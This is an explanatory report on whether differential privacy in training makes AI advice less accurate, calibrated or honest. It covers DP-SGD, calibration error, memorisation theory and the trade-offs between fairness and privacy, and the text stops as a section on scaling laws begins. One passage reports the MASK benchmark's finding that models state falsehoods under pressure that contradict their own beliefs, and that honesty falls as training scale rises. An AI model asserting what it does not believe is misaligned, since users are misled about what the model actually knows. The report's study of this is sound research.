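# Do privacy guarantees make AI advice less calibrated and less honest?

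## Differential privacy, calibration and honesty defined

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. It dates from 2006 and first applied to database statistics, but engineers now also use it when training AI models on sensitive material such as medical records. To stay within the limit, they restrict how much any single record can influence the model, then add random noise. Both steps discard information, so the resulting model may predict less well, give unreliable confidence estimates, or generate more false statements. Researchers disagree about how large these losses are and whether they are avoidable.

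Suppose a man leaving hospital after treatment for heart failure asks the hospital's model, which was trained on earlier patients' records, how likely he is to be readmitted within thirty days. The model gives a risk of 10%, or 90% confidence that he will stay out, so he tells his daughter that she need not move in for the month. He needs the prediction to be right, and he needs the 90% to match how often patients given that figure stay out. If one in four of them come back, the risk is two and a half times what the model told him. The earlier patients need protection from anyone who might use the model to find out that they were treated there. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat et al., 2025), a review of 74 studies, lists this attack, known as membership inference, among the risks that medical models face.

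### The guarantee

Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that match except that one of them has a single extra record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget. Smaller means stronger privacy, and ε = ∞ means no protection at all.

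For ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so one person's record can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely as it would have been without that record, plus a tiny allowance δ. For ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981. Suppose that without the man's file, the model would reproduce a phrase from it by chance in one training run out of 10,000. The guarantee allows his file to raise that chance to roughly 7 in 10,000 at ε = 2 and to almost 30% at ε = 8.

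The same arithmetic limits what a snooper can learn. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the man's file was in the training data can end up at most 88% sure at ε = 2 (leaving δ aside), and 99.97% sure at ε = 8. On paper, the second limit is almost no protection, but it holds even against a snooper who already knows every other record in the dataset and only needs to learn whether this one is there. Real attackers usually know far less and are after more, such as the text of a whole file. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) report in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practitioners' guide from Google, that training at ε = 320 still cut the success of attempts to extract training text from language models fifteenfold. They call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, which puts 2 and 8 in the same tier, and they concede that there is no consensus on what to aim for.

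If the allowance δ is larger than 1/n, a procedure that picks one person out of n and publishes that person's data in full can still satisfy the definition of differential privacy. Practitioners therefore set δ far below one over the number of records. Near and Darais (2023) explain the problem in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST that a final version replaced in 2025.

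Differential privacy does not stop a model from learning about people in general. If the hospital's records show that heart failure patients who live alone are readmitted more often, the model can learn that and will raise its readmission estimate for a man who lives alone, whether or not his own file was in the data. Near and Darais treat this as a limit of the protection, since other people can still draw inferences about you. It helps people who want good advice, though, because most useful medical knowledge is general in this way. Knowledge that rests on only a few files is harder to learn under differential privacy.

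### What counts as one record

The inequality protects "one record", and the choice of what counts as a record is called the unit of privacy. Near and Darais think this choice often matters more than ε. In their example, a coffee stand sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single sale, the guarantee hides whether that customer bought 610 or 611 lattes, but not that they bought hundreds. If the unit is everything one person bought, it hides that too.

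Hospitals face the same choice between protecting a visit and protecting a patient, and the frequently ill, whom the model most needs to learn from, have the most visits. A guarantee for single examples also covers a whole person, but it weakens quickly as that person contributes more examples. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a case where each person contributes at most 20 examples, and a guarantee of ε = 2 per example becomes ε = 40 per person. Because e^40 is an eighteen-digit number, the formal limit is then almost meaningless. Methods that clip a person's entire contribution at once avoid this problem but usually reduce accuracy.

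The unit of protection is even less clear for text. Standard private training protects one row of the training batch, a run of a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Changing the run length from 32 to 128 tokens changes what the guarantee means, even though ε stays the same. Two models with ε = 8 may therefore offer very different protection, so any comparison of their accuracy has to begin by checking that the units match.

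Anything computed from a private model without going back to the private data keeps the same guarantee. Users can ask the model a million questions, and a developer can rescale its confidence figures on public data, without changing ε. Further analyses of the private data do weaken the guarantee. In the simplest accounting their ε values add up, so ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 1. The guarantee covers only the people in the training data. Ponomareva and colleagues point out in a footnote that if a question contains private information, the answer may too. The way the hospital trained its model therefore doesn't protect what the man types into it about his own heart.

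### One step of private training

Engineers train a neural network on batches of examples. For each example, they compute which small change to the model's parameters would reduce the error, then move the parameters in the average of those directions. An example's gradient is the vector that describes its influence on the parameters. The standard private version of this procedure is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) adapted to deep networks.

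1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for every example in it.
2. Clip: if a gradient is longer than a fixed maximum C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction. Leave shorter gradients alone.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the parameters a small distance against the result.

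Each record's gradient has to be clipped before averaging, because gradients have no natural upper limit. Without clipping, one unusual record could change the model by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide its influence. Clipping each gradient to a norm of at most C ensures that adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, so the engineer knows how much noise will hide the change.

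Here is an invented batch of four patients and a model with only two parameters, with C = 1.

| Patient | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| 4 | (−6, 8) | 10 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Average | (−0.6, 3.075) | | (0.15, 0.475) |

Patient 4, about whom the model was badly wrong, dominated the ordinary average. After clipping, the first parameter moves in the opposite direction. Clipping alone causes this distortion, since no noise has been added yet, and this is why clipping can make a model's confidence misleading. With σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the sum and 0.25 on the average, which is larger than the 0.15 signal on the first parameter. In a batch of 400 similar patients, the noise on the average would shrink to 0.0025, well below the signal. Private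 training therefore needs more data and computing power than ordinary training.

A full run repeats this step thousands of times, and each step uses part of the privacy budget. An accounting method adds up the total. Abadi and colleagues developed one that gives much tighter bounds than earlier methods. For a run of 10,000 steps that samples 1% of the data each time with σ = 4, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the older method gives 9.34 for the same training and noise. A reported ε is therefore a proven upper bound on leakage, and a better proof can lower it without any change to the training.

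### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Developers usually build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large general collection, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a smaller set of text, such as a hospital's discharge notes, for a particular job. DP-SGD protects only the data used in the stages where developers apply it.

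The usual method is ordinary pre-training on public text followed by private fine-tuning on the sensitive records. This preserves accuracy because the model has already learned most of what it needs before the private stage. If a hospital fine-tunes a model this way, the guarantee covers its patients' records but not a medical history that was posted on a web forum and ended up in the pre-training text. Later private training does not erase what the model has already memorised. *VaultGemma* (2025) raises this objection and describes a one-billion-parameter model that a Google team pre-trained from scratch under differential privacy, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The team trained for 100,000 steps, using batches of about 518,000 sequences to keep the noise tolerable.

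Even that guarantee applies only to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. A long document spans several sequences, and the sampling could draw the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate unit. If a hospital then fine-tunes such a model on its notes without differential privacy, the web text is still protected but the patients are not. The label "privately trained" is therefore of little use unless it names the dataset.

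### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, compute it in the standard way. They sort predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

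ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose the hospital's model has made twenty predictions about who will return.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 5 | 60% | 3 (60%) | 0 | 0 |
| 70–90% | 5 | 80% | 3 (60%) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 90–100% | 10 | 96% | 8 (80%) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
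| All | 20 | 83% | 14 (70%) | | ECE = 0.13 |

The model is right 70% of the time, but its confidence implies an accuracy of 83%. The overconfidence is in the most confident bin, where people are least likely to seek a second opinion.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer network designs made fewer classification errors but were less well calibrated. Calibration can also improve without any gain in accuracy. If the model in the table attached 70% to every prediction, its accuracy would be unchanged and its ECE would drop to zero, but the man leaving hospital would learn nothing about his own case from the figure. A low ECE is necessary for trustworthy advice but far from sufficient. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is how well the confidence figures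 separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is often poor even when calibration is good. In the paper's simulation of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, getting the error rate down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones.

### Correct, calibrated, honest

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right over many cases, and factual correctness is whether a single statement is true. A model's output is honest if it makes only claims that the model's own information supports and indicates when that information is insufficient, so an honest output can still be false.

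Suppose the model's internal probability that the man will stay out of hospital is 60%, but it writes "You will certainly not be readmitted," and he does stay out. The statement was correct but dishonest, because the model's information supported only 60%. If the model says "certainly" whenever it has evidence like this, it will be wrong about four times in ten, which is a calibration failure. If it had instead written "Probably not, about 60%" and the man had been readmitted within the week, the prediction would have been wrong but honest. It would also have been calibrated, provided that six in ten such patients stay out.

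Advice can also be honest but miscalibrated, and this may be the important case for private training. This happens if the model's internal probability is 90% and its sentence reports 90%, but the prediction holds for only 75% of such patients. Noise and clipping affect the parameters that produce the internal probability, so they could make it less accurate without changing how faithfully the model's sentences report it.

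In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test honesty separately from accuracy. They first put a model under pressure to give a false answer, for example by asking it to write a press statement, and record what it asserts. Then they ask about the same fact in neutral terms three times and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count a lie if the assertion contradicts the belief, and an inaccuracy if the belief contradicts the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). They argue that many tests presented as honesty tests actually measure accuracy.

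*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) makes the same distinction between stating what a model believes and stating what is true. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) requires both self-knowledge, meaning awareness of what the model does and does not know, and faithful expression of that knowledge. This is stricter than requiring a model not to lie, since a model with no grasp of its own limits fails even if it never contradicts itself.

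Hallucination is also defined inconsistently. In this report it means a false statement that a model generates as if it were fact. Yona and colleagues want to limit the word to confident errors and call cases where a model is sure and wrong "honest mistakes". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also excludes errors that come with a signal that the model may be wrong, and its audit found that most recent papers mix such categories together. So a rise in "hallucination" under privacy might be a rise in ignorance, overconfidence or both, depending on the study's definition. Hardly anyone has tested honesty in the strict sense on privately trained models. The experiments measure accuracy, calibration error and factual error, which bear on honesty only indirectly.

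### Groups and institutions

The subgroup gap is the difference between groups of people in how much accuracy or calibration they lose when a developer adds privacy. Suppose a model trained without privacy is right for 90% of patients in the majority group and 80% in a minority group that makes up a tenth of all patients, and private training lowers these figures to 87% and 70%. The majority loses 3 points and the minority loses 10, so the subgroup gap is 7 points. Overall accuracy falls by only 3.7 points, which hides the minority's larger loss. The subgroup gap doesn't include the 10-point difference that existed before privacy was added, which is a separate problem.

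ECE can also hide differences between subgroups. In the lowest bin of the calibration table, three of five predictions were right at 60% confidence, for a gap of zero. If the three correct predictions were all for men and the two wrong ones were both for women, the model was underconfident by 40 percentage points for the men and overconfident by 60 for the women, and the errors cancelled out. Mohammadi and colleagues found that most of the medical studies they reviewed report no subgroup analysis.

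Federated learning trains one model across many devices or hospitals, which send in model updates but keep their raw data. The updates can still leak information about that data, so federated learning alone gives no formal privacy guarantee, and developers often combine it with differential privacy.

Researchers disagree about how the privacy guarantee affects AI advice. Some argue that privacy must reduce accuracy on rare cases, because a model that may not depend much on any one person cannot learn what only a few people's records show. Others attribute most of the loss to current training methods and argue that better methods, more data and more computing power can reduce it. A third group argues that privacy protection improves advice, because a model that cannot memorise individuals has to learn patterns that carry over to new people.

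## The view that privacy must cost accuracy on rare cases

Suppose one patient developed a rare rash, and only that patient's file shows which of 25 possible drugs caused it. A model that learns this can warn the next patient who takes the drug, but a model trained with a privacy guarantee can hardly do so, because the guarantee limits how much any single file can change it. People who think privacy must reduce accuracy argue that data contain many cases like this, that no training method can recover what the guarantee hides, and that the loss mainly affects people with unusual cases.

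### Why rare cases need memorising

Feldman (2019) formalized the argument mathematically in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* He treats data as a mixture of many types, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few types are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. A model often cannot predict well on a type until it has seen an example of it, and in a long tail many types appear exactly once in the training data.

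Some of these one-off examples are outliers that will never recur, so learning their labels doesn't improve accuracy. Others belong to types that make up about one case in n, where n is the size of the training set. Those will probably come up again, so learning their labels helps. No algorithm can tell the two kinds apart from a single example, so the most accurate strategy is to remember the label of every one-off.

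Feldman puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency, among future cases, of a type that appeared once in training. In his example, 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the tenth most common type is a tenth as frequent as the most common). About 17% of the examples, some 8,500, are the only one of their type. Since τ₁ is about 0.47/n, each of these labels the model fails to learn adds roughly one error per 106,000 future cases. With ten possible labels, failing on all 8,500 adds about 7 percentage points to an error rate that would otherwise be about 15%.

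Feldman calls a label memorised if the model gets it right with the example in the training data but would probably get it wrong without it. Differential privacy limits this difference. Under his assumptions, the accuracy gap between private and ordinary training therefore cannot close completely, though he expects better techniques to narrow it.

Later experiments support the link between memorising and accuracy. Feldman and Zhang found that removing memorised examples from image datasets made the resulting models noticeably less accurate. They also found pairs of odd-looking pictures, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model classified the second correctly only if it had trained on the first. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorising rare features may also help a model with inputs that combine them. If so,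 Feldman's formula understates the loss of accuracy.

The argument holds only if rare types can't be predicted from the rest of the data. If the rash follows from a chemical property that many drugs share, a model can learn the rule from common cases without the one file. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, accepts the theory but says it is unclear how far it applies to typical datasets.

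### What a single record can teach

The definition of differential privacy gives a limit for the rash directly. Without the file, the model can only guess among 25 drugs, so it names the right one with probability 1/25, or 0.04. Let S be the set of all models that name the right drug. Adding the file can raise the probability of ending up in S to at most

e^ε × 0.04 + δ

At ε = 2, this limit is 7.39 × 0.04, or about 30%, plus the tiny δ. An ordinary model could learn the answer outright, but no private training method with that budget can do better than this limit, however much computing power the hospital uses. Feldman proves the general limit, e^ε × q + δ, where q is the probability of the most likely answer given all the other data. It applies even if the guarantee protects only the label, not the rest of the record.

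The limit weakens fast as more records contain the same fact. If ℓ records contain it, the budget for the group is ℓ × ε. At ε = 2, two records give a limit of 0.04 × e⁴, or about 2.2, and three give about 16. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, these limits rule out nothing. At ε = 8, even one record gives 0.04 × 2,981, or about 119. Applying the definition to wrong answers instead gives a cap of 99.97% in that case, which makes no practical difference. For one record, the limit disappears once e^ε exceeds the number of equally likely answers, which happens at ε ≈ 2.3 for a ten-way choice. At ε = 8, the definition restricts only guesses among more than 2,981 equally likely answers, so it still protects the exact wording of a patient's note but not the name of one drug out of 25.

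DP-SGD protects more than this arithmetic suggests, because Gaussian noise satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once and the reported ε is only one of them. The table compares the two limits. The Gaussian columns use δ = 10⁻⁵ and treat the whole training run as one release with Gaussian noise, which is roughly right for long runs.

| Records with the fact | ε = 2, definition alone | ε = 2, Gaussian noise | ε = 8, definition alone | ε = 8, Gaussian noise |
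|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 11% | no limit | 47% |
| 2 | no limit | 23% | no limit | 94% |
| 3 | no limit | 40% | no limit | 99.9% |

A hospital that trains with DP-SGD at ε = 8 has a model that can name the right drug from one file at most about half the time, although its privacy guarantee would permit a much higher rate. The extra loss comes from the choice of noise. Only the "definition alone" columns support the claim that privacy itself must reduce accuracy, and those bounds limit accuracy only when the privacy budget is small or there are very many possible answers.

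### Facts seen once and false statements

A model that lacks a fact could still generate nothing about it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes the theoretical case that missing facts turn into false statements. The paper studies arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. It calls a language model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that probability in real text. This differs from the calibration of confidence that ECE measures.

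Suppose that 20% of the facts in future text will be ones that the training data did not contain. A calibrated model must then give about 20% of its output to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber unseen truths, so nearly all of that 20% is false. The 20% itself can be estimated by an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate: the share of unseen facts is close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. In its simplest form, the theorem holds for at least 99% of training sets:

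hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are tiny when there are many falsehoods and n, the number of documents, is large. With a million documents, 7/√n is 0.007.

The theorem does not involve privacy and applies equally to a model trained without it (ε = ∞). The link to privacy depends on the idea that a private model treats some facts it has seen as if it had not seen them. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of facts, where 200 facts appear once and 80 appear twice. An ordinary calibrated model should hallucinate about 20% of the time (200 ÷ 1,000). By the same Good–Turing reasoning, the facts that appeared once will make up about 16% of future mentions (2 × 80 ÷ 1,000). If privacy kept the model from learning any of those facts, its hallucination rate would rise to about 36%. This is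 an extrapolation, and it assumes a privacy budget so small that the model learns nothing from a single mention, but it explains why privacy and hallucination might be linked.

Kalai and Vempala make the idealised assumptions that every document contains at most one such fact, every fact in the training data is true, nobody prompts the model, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without a further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are, the bound weakens as the corpus grows and eventually rules nothing out. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the relation broadly held in tests, but its strength varied so much between models and datasets that the theorem can't predict a hallucination rate.

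Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear several times in the training data, such as well-known book titles, or about things that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Despite their paper's title, they do not think hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem covers models that have only been pre-trained, and later training can reduce false statements while making calibration worse.

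### Privacy against equal accuracy

If rare cases lose the most accuracy, groups with many rare cases should lose more than others. Feldman gives an example with 60,000 training examples, 50,000 from one group and 10,000 from another. Each group has 5,000 types and ten possible labels. At a privacy budget of about 1.8, limiting memorisation adds at least 1.5 percentage points of error for the large group and 3.5 for the small one. The method treats both groups the same, but the small group has fewer examples of each type.

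Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, asked whether a private model can be fair, where fairness requires equal rates of false positives and false negatives across groups. They report cases in which differential privacy rules out exact equality, even if the algorithm has full access to the distribution of the data. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof that a fair and private classifier can do no better than one that gives everybody the same answer. He then proved a stronger version that also covers approximate fairness.

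Agarwal's proof assumes pure differential privacy, meaning δ = 0. Changing the data a little at a time then can never take the probability of a particular model from above zero to zero, because e^ε times zero is still zero. So if training can produce a model on one population, it can produce that model on every population. If training also guarantees fairness, every model it can produce must be fair on every population. But if a model predicts readmission for one patient and not for another, it is badly unfair on a population where the first patient's group is never readmitted and the second patient's group always is. Only models that predict the same outcome for everybody can therefore meet both guarantees.

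The result holds at ε = 1,000 as well as at ε = 0.1, which suggests that it depends little on how much privacy people get. It does depend on fairness being certain, on every conceivable population being possible, and on δ being exactly zero. When these conditions are relaxed, privacy and approximate fairness can be combined. Cummings and colleagues themselves give an efficient private algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that provide privacy, with δ above zero, while aiming for equal error rates across groups. Accuracy still suffers, but less if the model is allowed to use a person's group when making the prediction.

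Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, drop the demand for certainty and allow δ above zero, so their result bears more directly on real training. They assume a population with a few common types and a very large number of rare ones, where the label of one type can't be used to predict the label of another. They also assume that the algorithm makes no mistakes on types it has seen more than once. For budgets below 1.11, they prove that a private algorithm can then have an overall error of at most 2.5% and an error rate on the rare types at least 50 percentage points higher. A model with average accuracy above 97% can therefore be wrong at least half the time on rare types.

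A simple private classifier flips each yes-or-no label with probability 47.5%, which gives ε = 0.1, and then answers with the majority label for each type. For a type seen once, the answer is wrong 47.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. For a type seen more than 6,000 times, the flips average out and the answer is wrong at most 5% of the time.

Two features of the theorem limit what it shows about privacy. First, it measures unfairness as the error on rare types minus the overall error, which includes mistakes on types missing from the training data that an ordinary model would also get wrong. Second, its general result on rarely seen types covers only those that appear fewer than about 0.69/ε times. At ε = 0.1 that means types with fewer than six examples, which the algorithm must get wrong more than one time in six if there are two equally likely labels. At ε = 1 it covers no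 type that appears in the data. Sanyal and colleagues add that some real datasets may allow private models that are both fairer and more accurate, and in their own measurements groups of similar size did not all lose the same amount of accuracy.

### "I don't know" is also private

None of these theorems requires a private model to give false answers. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question ignores its training data, so it satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the earlier theorem to prompts and refusals in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and note that such a model makes no errors. A hospital can also train a model privately and have it decline to answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Choosing the threshold on private records uses some of the privacy budget, but choosing it on public data uses none.

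Ordinary models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they give false answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama gave false answers 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined more often. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts that do not exist, and the rate of invented answers ranged from 7.3% to 73.3%. The models that refused most often on nonexistent concepts also tended to refuse more on real ones. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing to tests that give a blank answer the same zero as a wrong one. A developer can change that scoring without changing the privacy budget.

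The single-record limit is stricter for a model that declines to answer instead of guessing. The 30% for the rash came from multiplying a 1 in 25 chance of a lucky guess by 7.39. A model that never guesses starts from zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any e^ε, so only δ remains. At any budget, a model that always declines without the file must almost always decline with it. If it named the drug only when the file was in the training data, the answer would reveal that the file was there. The patient with the rash then gets "I don't know" from an honest private model, where an ordinary model might have given the warning. The view is therefore hard to dispute for facts that rest on one person's record, because privacy removes knowledge that no training method can restore.

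This view explains much less of what researchers observe at the privacy budgets developers often choose. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that privately fine-tuned models made more false statements even at ε = 8 and 16. At ε = 16, the factor e^ε is about 8.9 million, so the definition of differential privacy alone places almost no limit on learning a fact found in only one record if the model could already guess it once in nine million tries. The private models also stated wrong facts where they could have left them out, which no privacy guarantee requires. They learned a fact only when it recurred several times.

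## The view that the cost comes from training methods and can shrink

The definition of differential privacy explains little of the rise in false statements that Ramesh and colleagues found at ε = 16. Researchers who treat the problem as one of engineering blame the training method. DP-SGD adds noise to every update, and how much the noise hurts depends on the batch size, the number of steps, the amount of data and what the model had learned beforehand, all of which an engineer can change without changing ε. On this view, a private model gives poor advice because its training recipe was poor, and the loss should shrink as recipes improve.

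### How batch size, steps and data set the noise

DP-SGD adds noise of size σ × C to the sum of the clipped gradients, so the average over a batch of B records has noise of σ × C ÷ B. In the invented hospital example, σ stayed at 1 while the batch grew from 4 patients to 400. In practice, σ would have to grow too to keep the same ε, because each record is more likely to be in a larger batch, so each step can reveal more about it. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that, with the number of passes over the data fixed, a batch k times larger needs a σ about √k times larger. The noise on the average therefore still falls, but by a factor of about √k instead of k.

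In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) computed the exact values for a two-million-parameter image classifier trained with 80 passes over 50,000 images at ε = 8.

| Batch size | Steps | Noise multiplier σ | Noise per parameter (σ ÷ batch, in units of C) | Length of the whole noise vector (in units of C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 62,500 | 0.58 | 0.0091 | 12.9 |
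| 1,024 | 3,906 | 1.07 | 0.0010 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 800 | 1.98 | 0.0004 | 0.56 |
| 25,000 | 160 | 4.14 | 0.0002 | 0.23 |

From the top row to the bottom, σ rises sevenfold and the batch size 390-fold, so the noise on each parameter falls about 55-fold. The last column gives the combined noise across all two million parameters. At a batch size of 64, the noise is 13 times longer than the longest gradient any image may contribute, so the model's parameters change mostly at random. Every row processes the same number of images, so larger batches reduce the noise with little extra computing until too few training steps remain. In the tests, private training did best with batches of 5,000 to 10,000 images, whereas ordinary training did best with 256 or fewer.

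Once σ is well above 1, the accounting simplifies to roughly

noise per parameter ≈ constant × C × √(steps × log(1/δ)) ÷ (n × ε)

where n is the number of records. The batch size has dropped out, so for a fixed number of steps an even larger batch only uses more computing power. Ponomareva and colleagues put the point of diminishing returns near n × √(ε ÷ steps). For 50,000 images, ε = 8 and 800 steps, that is a batch of 5,000. The formula also shows why data matters so much. A hospital with 5,000 patient records has ten times as much noise in each update as a network of hospitals with 50,000, at the same ε and number of steps.

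A study that compares private and ordinary training at the same batch size will therefore tend to overstate how much privacy degrades a model. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses batches of 64 in every condition so that the privacy mechanism is the main difference. This suits its purpose of comparing how much the models memorise, but any accuracy loss in such a design is partly due to using a batch size that suits ordinary training.

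Engineers have other ways to reduce the noise or its effect:

- Better accounting. A tighter proof permits less noise for the same ε, and *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) points out that this improves accuracy without any change to how the model learns.
- Correlated noise. Balle and McKenna (2025), in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, describe Google's open-source library for private training, which can generate noise at one step that partly cancels the noise of earlier steps.
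- Growing batches. Gradients shrink as a model improves, so the noise gradually drowns them out. *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021) met this by raising the batch from 262,144 to about a million over 7,500 steps, which also cut the number of examples processed by 14%.
- Cheaper tuning. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, showed how to find a good learning rate (the size of each step) on a small private model and carry it over to a larger one. The usual transfer method fails under privacy because the noise swamps the gradient as the model gets wider. They fix this by matching the ratio of signal to noise in every layer.

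Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, has a limited effect. Gaponov and colleagues also trained a 30-million-parameter language model on about 586,000 text sequences at ε = 8. With each optimiser at its best batch size, the four they tested ended within 0.25 of each other on the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Without privacy, the gap between the best and worst optimiser was 0.9. The best private model had a loss of 6.33, against 3.86 for a model trained without privacy. These losses are equivalent to being uncertain among about 560 and 47 equally likely tokens, respectively. No optimiser could close this gap with so little data.

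Some published results also look better than they should. Gaponov and colleagues tried many learning rates on the private data and, as is common, left that search out of the privacy accounting, so the true ε is higher than the one they reported.

### Starting from public data

Before anyone could pre-train a large model privately, the most effective fix was to pre-train on public data and fine-tune privately, so the model had less to learn during private training. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) combined this approach with large batches and found that runs with a higher signal-to-noise ratio early in training produced better models. The survey *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports only modest losses from privately fine-tuning the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

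Pre-training greatly improved the accuracy of private image models. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares results on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of everyday object. Private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8. After pre-training on four billion web images, private fine-tuning reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about the same as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone.

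Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless object to calling such models private. Their main example is a real person, Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 could complete because he had once put it in a document that ended up online. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its users' chats at ε = 0.1, a very strong guarantee, and advertised the result as privacy-preserving, Peter W. could type his name and see the model fill in his number, fax and address. The company would still have kept its guarantee, which covered only the chats. GPT-2's training data also included material that people never chose to publish, such as a transcript of a long private conversation that someone else had posted.

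Tramèr and colleagues reject the reply that the harm happened when the data went online, and that companies only need to explain better what the guarantee covers. They argue that a model can pass a detail to people who would never have found the original page, much as someone does harm by gathering a stranger's scattered details in one place. They also doubt that the public, which already finds differential privacy hard to follow, will accept that the guarantee covers only some of its data. They suggest pre-training on curated sources such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners agreed to this use, though they acknowledge that much of the benefit of pre-training has so far come from huge uncurated collections.

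They also question the accuracy figures. Every category in CIFAR-10, a popular small-image test, also appears in ImageNet, so a model that has trained on ImageNet has little left to learn privately. OpenAI's CLIP model scored 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on it, which is perfect privacy (ε = 0) but doesn't measure private learning. Sensitive data may also look quite different from web data. Another web-trained model scored 59.6% on a medical image test, barely better than guessing.

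Later experiments partly answered this second objection. Researchers took models trained on public web data, privately fine-tuned them on specialised data, including chest X-rays, and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence, but note that the experiments did not compare these models with one trained privately from scratch, so nobody can tell how much the public data helped.

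The privacy objection is harder to answer. The accuracy gains come partly from the pre-training data of people who get no protection, because the guarantee covers only the patients in the fine-tuning data. A developer who wants to protect both groups has to pre-train privately too, and the model then has to learn far more despite the noise that private training adds.

### Scaling laws for private pre-training

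Scaling laws are formulas fitted to many small training runs to predict how well a larger run will go. Developers use them to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted them for private pre-training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*.

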